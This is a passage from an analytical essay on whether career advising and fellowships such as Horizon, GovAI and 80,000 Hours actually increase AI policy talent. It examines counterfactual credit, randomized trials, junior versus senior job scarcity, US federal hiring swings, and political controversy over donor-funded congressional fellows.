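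Leah's case could fit either version. Both organisations were necessary if she would never have considered policy without the call and could not have afforded to move to Washington without Horizon's salary. But perhaps she would have found the fellowship through a friend, or the adviser would have sent her to TechCongress if Horizon had turned her down. In that case, each organisation could replace part of what the other did.

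The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit so that the shares add up to the total. It averages what each helper would add on arrival across every order in which the helpers could have arrived. Each of the two groups gets 25 units in both versions of Sally's story. This is fair, but it can be a poor guide to spending. If either group alone would have been enough, a donor could close one and lose nothing, even though that group was credited with 25 units. 80,000 Hours had looked at several ways of sharing credit and found major drawbacks in all of them.

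A donor deciding whether to continue one grant can reasonably ask what would be lost if only that organisation closed, but someone evaluating the whole field has to ask what would be lost if all the organisations in it closed. Coefficient Giving needs both answers because it has funded 80,000 Hours, Horizon and Talos, and could easily pay for the same success several times.

Double counting also happens within organisations. 80,000 Hours credited advising with any plan change that a call had partly caused or only revealed. It suggested dividing the totals by two or three to estimate the effect of advising alone. For people advised in the second half of 2017, that would reduce the result from 0.7 points an hour to between 0.24 and 0.36. Among 13 people with plan changes rated 100, only five named advising as the most important cause, and four named a conversation with someone else in the movement.

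### Comparison groups

The most reliable way to learn what would have happened anyway is to compare people who got help with similar people who didn't. Animal Advocacy Careers ran randomized trials of its career calls and its online course, which it described on the EA Forum. The share of people who reported a new job or other role that they thought would help them to help animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the group offered a call than in the control group. Those offered a call also rated the change in their expected impact higher, but only by about a quarter of a step on the answer scale.

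Animal Advocacy Careers offered places on the course to 161 of 321 applicants. Of those 161, 120 completed at least a tenth of the material and 42 finished it. The share of people reporting small changes to their long-term career plans was about 20 percentage points higher in the invited group than in the control group. The analysis rightly included everyone invited who gave usable answers, not just those who finished. The finishers were probably the most motivated, so comparing only them with the whole control group would have reintroduced selection bias.

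As with the calls, a reanalysis found no statistically significant effects, and more people dropped out of the control groups than out of the invited groups. A commenter who had helped with the studies wrote that he would have been more cautious about the results because of this uneven dropout, and that the people who remained in the two groups differed in ways the service couldn't have caused.

Missing survey answers can make a harmful service look helpful. Suppose the invited group and the control group each have 60 people. In the invited group, 50 answer the survey and 15 of them have new jobs. In the control group, 35 answer and five have new jobs. Among those who answered, the service seems to have raised the rate from 14 to 30 per cent. But if everyone who didn't answer in the control group found a job and no one who didn't answer in the invited group did, the true rates are 50 per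 cent for the control group and 25 per cent for the invited group, so the service lowered the rate. That extreme is unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the survey answers.

The commenter suggested paying people enough to answer a later survey, and continuing to follow their careers on LinkedIn. The person rating the profiles shouldn't know who received help. These changes would suit AI policy well, because most people who work in think tanks or legislatures have public job histories.

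A trial of advising calls in animal advocacy can't show how well AI policy advising works, because the employers, salaries and competition for jobs are different and 80,000 Hours has more contacts to offer. The trial's main lesson is that users can give encouraging answers about a service even when a fair comparison leaves its effect in doubt.

A fellowship such as Horizon could estimate its effect without random selection by comparing the fellows it narrowly accepted with the finalists it narrowly rejected. If 90 per cent of the fellows and 60 per cent of the rejected finalists worked in policy two years later, Horizon could claim to have made the difference for about 30 in every 100 fellows, rather than 90. That might be slightly too high, because the fellows were probably a little stronger to begin with. But some rejected finalists might have entered policy through another fellowship,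 in which case the comparison would understate what fellowships achieve together.

Even a perfect randomised trial can give the wrong answer if its participants compete with each other. Suppose 20 people apply for ten policy jobs, and ten of them are chosen at random for coaching. If seven coached and three uncoached applicants are hired, coaching seems to raise a person's chances from 30 to 70 per cent. But employers would have filled all ten jobs anyway, so the field has gained only if the coached applicants do the work better. To detect this displacement, researchers could coach most applicants in some cities and few in others, then check whether more jobs were filled in the cities with more coaching and whether uncoached applicants were less likely to be hired there.

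## Whether AI policy lacks people or jobs

Recruiting more people into AI policy helps most when posts would otherwise stay empty, when the people hired are much better than the runners-up, or when they go on to create posts for others. Career services have mostly assumed that AI policy has a talent constraint, meaning that it lacks suitable people more than money or jobs, but many unsuccessful applicants have concluded the opposite.

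### Employers who can't find people

Congress is the most familiar example of a shortage. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that technical talent is scarce, "especially on the right". Staffers come to him having been told only that their boss wants to do something on AI. State legislators are also taking up the subject, and by the time the article appeared, they had introduced 1,346 bills on AI across 48 states in 2026.

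Employers outside government also report trouble hiring. According to Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, leaders of AI safety organisations found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. He didn't say how many of the 38 leaders named each group, or how many hire for policy jobs.

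MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and published the findings on the EA Forum. For governance jobs, the main gap was people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about technical research, so this finding comes from only a few people. BlueDot also heard from more than ten hiring managers, some of them in policy, who struggled most to find people able to lead work without supervision.

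None of the three organisations measured how many policy jobs stay vacant, or for how long. For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) gathered what she could find on hiring from the previous three years or so, and concluded that there is almost no public information about what policy employers need. The most comprehensive public account she found dates from 2023. The organisations that ask about shortages also tend to train or recruit people themselves, and employers lose nothing by saying that excellent candidates are rare.

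Changes in pay are better evidence because they cost the employer money. Horizon's latest pay rise was much larger for fellows than for junior fellows, as one would expect if experienced people were scarce and beginners weren't. However, one organisation's pay scale isn't conclusive evidence.

### Applicants for each place

GovAI had about 220 applications for each fellowship place in 2025. In a job advert, *Hiring Associate*, it asks how to find the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications, or one in 500. *Hiring Specialist*, a GovAI advert from the summer of 2025, has the same wording, so the numbers are probably an illustration rather than a count from one round.

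Other fellowships are also hard to get into. ERA took 31 fellows from 631 applications in 2023, about one in 20, and this was more than it had planned because the applications were so good (*Hiring Retrospective*, 2023). Israel Mason-Williams, a doctoral student, wrote that Talos had chosen him as one of 20 fellows from "thousands of applicants" for its spring round (*Israel Mason-Williams*, 2025). If that means at least 2,000, there were 100 or more for each place. Applications to Horizon's programmes tripled in 2025, though the launch of its Career Accelerator that April may account for part of the rise.

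These ratios exaggerate the competition, because one person may apply to six fellowships and many applications are hopeless. MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers, accepted 4.3 per cent of the people who started an application for its summer 2025 round but about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. Someone who works on careers in animal advocacy said that of more than 1,200 applications for one job, over 800 were nonsense or showed very little effort. Even if nine in ten of GovAI's applications were that poor, it would still have had 22 serious ones for each place.

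Zurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance work, and found that at least a few had the opposite problem, accepting fewer people than they had room for. She thinks they may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. They may also have set their requirements very high, or rejected good people by mistake.

She guesses that several hundred people a year finish these programmes, and many of them compete for a few junior jobs. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations that publish their openings in machine-readable form. Only 6 per cent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title. A job counted as open to beginners if its title indicated this or its description called for no more than two years' experience.

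A count on a single day overstates the share of senior jobs, because they stay open longer. If a junior job closes after two weeks because 500 people have applied, while a search for a policy director lasts six months, the director's job is about 13 times as likely to be open that day. The eight organisations also aren't representative of AI policy as a whole, which includes legislatures, ministries and company policy teams. Even so, four junior vacancies are very few for a field in which hundreds of people complete fellowships each year.

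### Scarce seniors, surplus juniors

The two positions are compatible, because a lack of senior people can cause a lack of junior jobs. According to the MATS interviews, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. Recruiting one experienced manager might make room for three of the graduates already waiting, but recruiting more graduates does nothing to relieve the shortage of supervisors.

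The interviews mainly concerned technical research, but policy has a similar problem. Much of what a good staffer knows, such as when to push a bill or whom to speak to first, comes from working in government and can't be learned by reading. Employers want this experience before they hire, but beginners need a job to get it. The leaders Barnes surveyed thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, which is about what a fellow gains from a placement and a first permanent job. If they are right, the shortage of experienced people is partly due to a shortage of places to gain experience. If candidates must also show that they can lead work without supervision, as BlueDot's interviews suggest, more fellowships may take longer to help.

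Employers' own requirements also create some of the shortage. Zurek found that jobs in operations and field-building often attract hundreds of applicants, but that the organisations consider almost none of them good enough. They want people who are both experienced and committed to reducing the risks of AI, but mostly find committed beginners and experienced people with other priorities. She wrote that outside AI safety, almost nobody except effective altruism organisers has field-building experience. A reader replied that the environmental, labour and civil rights movements have employed such people for decades, and that AI safety organisations might be looking in the wrong places.

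Citizenship can matter as much as skill outside Washington too. The European Commission's AI Office in Brussels enforces parts of the AI Act, and EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member states. A British graduate of a London fellowship therefore can't fill most of the posts for which employers want Europeans. Another reader of Zurek's review complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Britain, and that the few open to everyone else are for technical people. Employers can therefore be short of EU citizens who understand machine learning even while they turn away hundreds of well-qualified applicants from countries such as Kenya.

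Political party further divides the American job market. A Republican member of Congress is unlikely to hire someone who has only worked in progressive advocacy, however much that person knows about AI. To address the shortage on the right, Hammond's organisation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship that trains mid-career people already working in Congress or the administration, which adds expertise without adding job seekers.

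### More applications than anyone can read

A job can stay vacant even when suitable people have applied. GovAI said in *Hiring Manager* (2025) that selection was taking up more and more of its resources and that it was constrained by its capacity to vet candidates. Its two-person hiring team was running three or four rounds at once. Spending two minutes on each of the 18,000 fellowship applications it received that year would have taken 600 hours, or about four months of one person's time.

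Smaller organisations may have nobody whose main job is hiring. *Solving the "Last-Mile" Hiring Bottleneck*, a post by a recruiter (10jwahl, 2026), describes employers that get hundreds of applications through job boards such as 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, can't process them, and leave important jobs open for months. The recruiter had a reason to stress the problem, because they were offering a free trial of a service to screen applicants and hoped to win an $80,000 grant for it. The post gives no figures on how many employers are affected. Less than three weeks earlier, the same recruiter had asked readers of *Exploring a downstream recruiting support service for EA-aligned orgs* whether the problem was real or overstated.

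The account is plausible, and it weakens the evidence each side relies on most. A job that has been open for six months may have had three excellent applicants in the first week whom nobody noticed. A good enough applicant may have been rejected because a tired reader spent 90 seconds on her CV. In such cases, extra recruiting does harm because each new application leaves less time for the others.

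Overloaded employers also rely more on people they know. In the MATS interviews, having worked with a candidate or hearing strong praise from a trusted colleague gave employers far better evidence than credentials, job interviews or publications. Relying on such evidence is a sensible way for a small organisation to avoid a damaging hiring mistake, but a civil servant who knows nobody in the field may lose to a weaker candidate with a well-known referee.

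Several remedies would require few resources. Zurek suggests that fellowships tell rejected finalists when they were good enough but there was no room, and that applicants who narrowly miss a place at one programme be allowed to skip the first round at others. MATS reports that employers would value a structured evaluation from each fellow's mentor. Some employers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them observe four or five times as many candidates as three-month projects do, though even four weeks would be hard to arrange for a candidate with a job and children.

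Discouraging weak applicants would also reduce the number of people applying. A staff member at 80,000 Hours opposed this because people are bad at judging whether they suit a job. She thought women and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to rule themselves out of jobs they might have excelled at.

### The reply from 80,000 Hours

A frustrated observer argued on an effective altruist forum that the movement had far more job seekers than jobs. Staff of 80,000 Hours replied that almost all high-impact jobs are outside the movement's own organisations. They wrote that too few people work on the problems effective altruism tries to solve, even if the movement itself isn't short of people, and that the world needs many more people working on catastrophic risks.

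One of them compared the 715 jobs then listed on the 80,000 Hours board with the number of people who consider themselves effective altruists, perhaps 5,000 to 10,000. Even if a large share of those people were looking for work, the jobs couldn't all have hundreds of applicants from the movement. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the jobs are easy to get. If 1,000 effective altruists each applied for 30 of the 715 jobs, there would be about 42 applications per job from them alone, and employers such as RAND or a Senate committee get most of their applicants from outside the movement.

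The distinction between working in a movement and working on a problem is sound. A chip-export office in a trade ministry may badly need someone who understands AI, and people who look only at effective altruist charities will miss that need. But if the ministry has no budget for the post, or hires only trade lawyers, even a very capable AI specialist can't get the job. The reply from 80,000 Hours therefore depends on whether governments, the largest potential employers in AI policy, are hiring people who understand AI.

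### Federal hiring in 2025 and 2026

The American government's demand for AI specialists has changed direction twice in about two years. According to Lawfare (2025), the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge had brought in 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, and its task force planned to hire more than 500 experts in the year to September 2025. Many of these were data scientists and engineers rather than policy staff.

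In February 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, prepared for dismissals under President Trump. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. It reported that this would gut the agency's US AI Safety Institute, which studied the safety of advanced AI. Lawfare put the number at risk at 497. But in early March, Axios (2025) confirmed that NIST had dismissed 73 people, 42 of them from the offices that support American chip manufacturing, and that none were technical staff.

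Even the smaller cut was bad for recruiters, because probationary employees are mostly recent hires. Dismissing them means losing the people a hiring drive has just persuaded to leave other jobs. The threat of dismissals may also have deterred applicants. An engineer considering a federal job in February 2025 would have read that hundreds of new recruits were about to be dismissed, and couldn't have known that most would stay.

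NIST was recruiting again by 19 December 2025, when it called for AI experts to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported that the centre was growing to carry out 17 tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan. Experts could join as federal employees or guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

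In later adverts, NIST said it had "a severe shortage of candidates". One advert was for a social scientist to manage CAISI's relations with the leading AI companies, and another was for a specialist to evaluate AI systems and track threats to national security. The phrase is weaker evidence of scarcity than it sounds, because it is also a legal formula. A severe shortage is one of the grounds on which a federal agency may use "direct hire", which lets it skip parts of the normal competitive process. The formula describes whole occupations at the agency, so it doesn't show how many people applied for these two jobs.

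The number of posts is also limited. NIST's careers page, which now calls the centre CAISSI, describes small teams that work in person in Washington or San Francisco, and lists American citizenship as a requirement. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, adds that no statute authorises the centre and that it lacks proper funding. A later administration could close it more easily than an office created by Congress.

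Transformer reports that the British government exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could attract top specialists. This is consistent with a shortage of people willing to work for the normal salary, which the government relieved by paying more. The same specialists might not have applied for an ordinary civil service job, even if many career guides had recommended it.

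Candidates bear most of the risk when public hiring swings like this. Someone who started a two-year master's degree in 2023 to work at the AI Safety Institute would have graduated into the dismissals of 2025, while someone who started a year later would have graduated when its successor was hiring. An adviser could have correctly told both of them that government was short of AI expertise, even though their job prospects at graduation were very different.

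### One dedicated post in the House

*Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported on 20 October that Moran, a Texas Republican in the House, was looking for an AI fellow to join his personal staff in the next Congress. As far as Irwin could tell, no House member directly employed anyone who worked only on AI. Other members' staff handle AI alongside several other subjects.

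Moran already has a legislative staffer who covers AI, and wants to add someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. He had introduced a bill that would require companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and had co-sponsored one that would require them to be able to shut down their models. Irwin expects other members to create similar positions.

The story is better evidence that Congress lacks AI jobs than that it lacks people to fill them. The House has 435 voting members. If Moran's office is the first to look for its own full-time AI specialist, the others have had no such vacancy for recruiters to fill. They have chosen to spend their staff budgets on other things, or to accept fellows whom somebody else pays. A specialist who wanted such a job in 2025 would have found no opening, even though members and their staff badly needed the knowledge.

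Most of the technical expertise in Congress comes from committee staff, who brief members and their offices. The majority party hires most of these staff, so an election can quickly change which party's specialists are in demand. Irwin wrote that Republicans were expected to lose the House in November 2026. If they do, Democrats will choose most of the House committee experts from January, and some Republican specialists will lose their jobs, even though Hammond says such people are hardest to find in their party. Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle the most important AI bills, so his fellow will also give him advice he would otherwise have to get from others.

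### The cost of looking

An independent researcher surveyed people looking for effective altruist jobs in August and September 2023, and published the results in 2024. The survey went out through two of the movement's chat groups, Successif's online community and the 80,000 Hours group on LinkedIn, and received 91 responses. The researcher then interviewed 19 respondents for about 15 minutes each. Their interests included AI governance, animal welfare, climate change and global health.

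About 70 per cent were students, recent graduates or people with less than ten years' experience, and only 3 per cent had worked for twenty years or more. Of the 84 who described how they felt about their search, 75 expressed negative feelings such as stress or hopelessness. The interviewees had been looking for four months on average, and one for three years. They complained that employers published each step of the process but not how they made decisions, and rejected applicants after hours of paid or unpaid tests without giving useful feedback. Several believed they had failed because they hadn't gone to a famous university or didn't have the right friends. Some were running out of savings, and one could apply only from work because they had no reliable computer at home.

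The study shows how a long job search can affect people, but not how common those effects are. People who found a job within two weeks had little reason to stay in groups for job seekers, and unhappy people may have been more willing to answer. The study also had no comparison group, and looking for work is unpleasant in most fields. It did not include employers. The researcher concluded that demand for these jobs exceeds supply, but the main evidence came from earlier forum posts, which suggested that 47 to 124 people were rejected for each opening.

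Even unsuccessful applications take a lot of time. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded 22 hours on one unsuccessful application to MATS: four on the general form, thirteen on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Policy fellowships usually require less work at the start. But if GovAI's applicants spent an average of two hours each, they would together spend about 440 hours for every place, almost as many hours as a fellow would work during the three-month fellowship.

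Retraining costs much more than applying for a job. A software engineer who leaves her job for a year to study policy gives up that year's salary, and the gap on her CV may lower her pay when she goes back. How much she loses depends partly on what she learned. Employers in many industries will pay for someone who can evaluate AI systems, but few need someone who knows which House subcommittee oversees export controls. She can reduce the loss by studying part-time and by applying for a few jobs before she resigns.

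### Creating posts instead

If jobs are scarcer than applicants, money might do more good if spent on creating posts than on recruiting. The best-known proposal is to restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to give its members technical advice. A bipartisan board of legislators, with the parties balanced, approved its studies. The office produced about 750 reports before Congress closed it in 1995, during a drive for smaller government led by the Republican Speaker, Newt Gingrich.

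The idea has support on both the left and the right. Hammond's colleague Zach Graves and Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued for a new version in 2018. Max Moran made a similar case from the left in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026). He noted that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, and that members have few other sources they can trust.

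Graves estimates that a modern office would cost nearly $100 million a year, compared with $45 million in today's money when the old one closed. That would pay for more than 600 Horizon fellowships, at about $150,000 each. Most fellows would leave within a year or two, though, while an office could keep its staff for decades. Congress could also pay for more committee experts or set up an office to study regulation. Kosar says Congress has the power and the money to do any of these things but doesn't seem to want to. Many voters think it already has too many staff, so few members will argue for more.

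Donors can't create posts in Congress, but they can pay for new think tanks and advocacy groups. Zurek found no solid evidence on whether AI safety has too few founders. She guesses that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most. Incubators help founders, but they usually want people who already have some standing in the field, which many can get only through the same crowded fellowships. Zurek also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and that they are too busy to fund every promising project.

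A new policy institute also needs a director, an operations manager and a researcher who knows government, all of whom are already hard to hire. It may hire them from an existing institute, which then has fewer people to supervise its junior staff. New organisations are most useful when they bring in senior people from outside, such as a retiring official or a manager from another movement.

Expanding an existing body avoids some of these problems. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a team to take over part of the old technology office's work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing", but specialists who join it get permanent jobs and colleagues who can train them.

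## Political objections to donor-funded recruiting

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has helped fund the website where a graduate first reads about AI policy, the adviser who encourages her, the fellowship that places her in a senator's office and the think tank that may hire her afterwards. Most of that money comes from one couple with firm views about which dangers from AI matter most. Nobody elected them, and a voter reading a bill can't tell that someone paid by a donor helped draft it.

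The objection is that if each step attracts people who share the donors' concerns, such people will be overrepresented where governments write the rules, even if no one gives them secret instructions. A fellow who wants a think tank job next year also has a reason to please the people who fund think tanks. The member of Congress she works for can overrule her, but a busy member mostly chooses among the options staff present.

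### The 2023 investigations

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's main funder, was paying for more than a dozen of Horizon's AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for companies building advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

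Think tanks received far more money than the fellowship did. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million in two grants, and gave RAND $15.5 million in April and May 2023 alone. That April, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed members of another policy network a licensing proposal, asked them to keep it off the public internet, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND replied that the proposal wasn't final and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. The email is stronger evidence of an organised effort to persuade Congress than the fellows' placements are, because it concerns one policy and a known audience, but Alstott worked for RAND, not Horizon.

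Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Critics suspected a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, also sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine answered that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment into philanthropy.

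These ties are real, but they don't show that the funder wanted to enrich the companies. OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it, so the two companies weren't pushing for the same rule. Levine thought strict rules for the most advanced models would help smaller rivals, which wouldn't have to follow them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the rules would put today's leaders further ahead. He could be right even if everyone who supported licensing was sincerely afraid.

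He also argued that Congress pays attention to technology only briefly, so time spent on a possible catastrophe may leave less time for addressing biased or inaccurate systems already in use. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can discuss both, which is true, but a committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose which problem to address.

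### Who directs a fellow's work

The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government (Fortune, 2023). Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected on ethical grounds. He told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and shouldn't draft laws or brief members of Congress on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship had listed both drafting legislation and briefing members among the fellows' tasks.

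Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said Horizon doesn't steer fellows to particular offices or select them for their beliefs about long-term risks. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even when it paid for the first round directly. Horizon has since repeated that hosts alone decide what fellows do, and it refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome.

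Heinrich's office said that the senator makes the decisions and that senior aides supervise the fellow. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom it had since hired, worked largely on a law about computer chips and science. Blumenthal's office insisted that the senator was independent but wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Rounds's office didn't respond.

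These rules prevent a donor from giving a fellow orders, but they don't control who applies. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document stating that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't require any particular worldview. People sceptical of those risks might have read the document and not applied, though it doesn't prove that staff rejected sceptics. Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests when Politico checked it.

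Where Horizon advertises also affects who applies. Effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", a label that will attract people who already worry about them. Horizon also advertises through ordinary universities. A notice on a Rutgers University careers site describes the work as policy on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, which could easily attract people with no interest in effective altruism.

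### Whether fellows hold different views

There is little public evidence about what fellows believe. In November 2025, an unnamed source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of opinions on effective altruism and on controlling chip exports to China. The Examiner also found essays in which fellows criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposed heavy regulation. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that fellows' subjects included technology infrastructure in Africa and checking AI tools for fairness, neither of which is a typical concern of people who fear that AI will cause human extinction.

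The Examiner also found evidence to the contrary. Many effective altruists support export controls. In a profile, Horizon credited a fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls", and another fellow researched them at the Commerce Department. Both received offers to continue working in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

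Banks may have wanted the bill anyway, since many Republicans who worry about China support such controls for military reasons. He may also have taken a fellow because he already planned to work on chips. Because offices may take fellows to work on policies they already favor, a list of bills from offices with fellows can't establish whether the fellows influenced those bills.

None of this evidence compares fellows with other congressional staff. An outside researcher could make that comparison with an anonymous survey of new fellows, finalists whom Horizon rejected, and technology staffers from similar offices. The researcher would ask all three groups about licensing, chip exports and the risks they consider most urgent, then repeat the survey a year later. Differences between the views of fellows and rejected finalists at the start would suggest that selection favours certain views. If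 the differences appeared only later, the training or the work would be a more likely cause.

### Industry's own routes into government

In December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon 2023) described a similar arrangement partly funded by technology companies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, including those of Heinrich and Rounds, which already had Horizon fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 per cent of the money, and Horizon gave $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, proposed the programme to the association's chief executive over dinner and asked his friends at the companies to contribute.

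The association said the companies couldn't influence whom it selected or where the fellows worked. Mundie thought good policy required advice from people who build the technology. Stretton called the arrangement a conflict of interest, as he had with Horizon, and asked how people would feel if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

Outside money reaches congressional staff in several ways.

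| Programme | Who pays | What Congress gets |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy at first, with other donors since | Full-time fellows |
| Science association's AI fellows, 2023 | Five AI companies for about 35%, then foundations, non-profits and individuals | Six full-time fellows |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, 2023 | Google and Facebook as named sponsors | Two technology fellows |
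| TechCongress, 2023 | Foundations such as Knight and Ford, with no company money | Full-time fellows |
| Cato Institute | Its own donors | Courses for existing staff |

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says more than 225 congressional staffers have taken its courses since 2021. In its appeal to donors, it quotes someone who was pleased to see participants' perspectives "evolving over time". Donors paying to change staffers' minds is therefore not new, and Cato is open about its politics.

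Companies also brief Congress directly. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lobbyists advising members and staff with slides and briefing papers. In 2023, 460 organisations lobbied on AI, nearly three times as many as the year before. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million. These sums cover lobbying on all subjects, not only AI.

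The Examiner reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, nearly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025. But companies, unlike most charities, can also offer well-paid jobs to the officials who regulate them.

People also move from industry into government. Two of the six science association fellows had worked for big technology companies, and Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had worked for OpenAI. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that former employees are sometimes quite critical of the companies they left. The British government encourages such moves with fellowships that bring people from industry into its technology department for a year. Someone who has built AI systems knows things a lawyer doesn't, but may expect to return to the industry.

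The objection to hidden influence applies to companies and foundations alike, since both are private funders supporting people who help to write public rules. A chip company that pays for advice on exports stands to profit from the answer. A donor who fears a catastrophe may gain nothing, but can be just as attached to one answer and perhaps less willing to compromise. POGO has called on Congress to add safeguards to its fellowship programmes in general, and warns that even the appearance of a conflict of interest can damage public trust. A general rule is fairer than one aimed at effective altruists, because it doesn't require Congress to decide whose motives are good.

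### The administration's campaign

In 2023, critics mostly feared that donors were helping AI companies, but by 2025 the loudest critics accused the same donors of holding the companies back. In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology culture. She had mapped hundreds of organizations and traced more than $1 billion to a small group of donors, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest.

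Sacks pointed out that 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms. These figures don't show that donors caused the difference, because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and job markets. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which aren't the dangers these donors emphasise. Open Philanthropy said it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

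The attacks intensified in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the administration believed effective altruism's view of AI safety risked letting the country fall behind China. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* how officials cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* on an effort to make Anthropic's Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

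*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, Fortune, 2026) describes unusual agreement among officials about effective altruism. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. The movement was an easy target for a Republican administration, since about 70 per cent of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists leaned left. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) cites an Axios report that a White House memo called the movement's ideology "globalist and sectarian".

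The left has attacked the movement too. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that rich people in Silicon Valley embraced it because it justified hoarding wealth. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to start the movement, replied to the administration by pointing to the lives the movement's donations are expected to save. That answers the charge, which the White House memo also made, that effective altruists care more about shrimp than about families, but someone could approve of malaria nets and still object to donors paying for Senate staff.

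### What the campaign has changed

The posts, interviews and memo are on record, but any effect on hiring is conjecture. An official who reads that the White House considers effective altruists a threat might turn down a Horizon fellow to avoid trouble. A candidate might remove 80,000 Hours from her CV. Both are plausible but would leave little public evidence.

Horizon's current round will provide some evidence about the campaign's effect when fellows look for hosts in the spring. If agencies that used to take several fellows take none, the campaign is a likely reason, though budget cuts could also explain it. The number of applicants can't show whether the campaign put people off, because applications closed about two weeks before the Defense Department's post.

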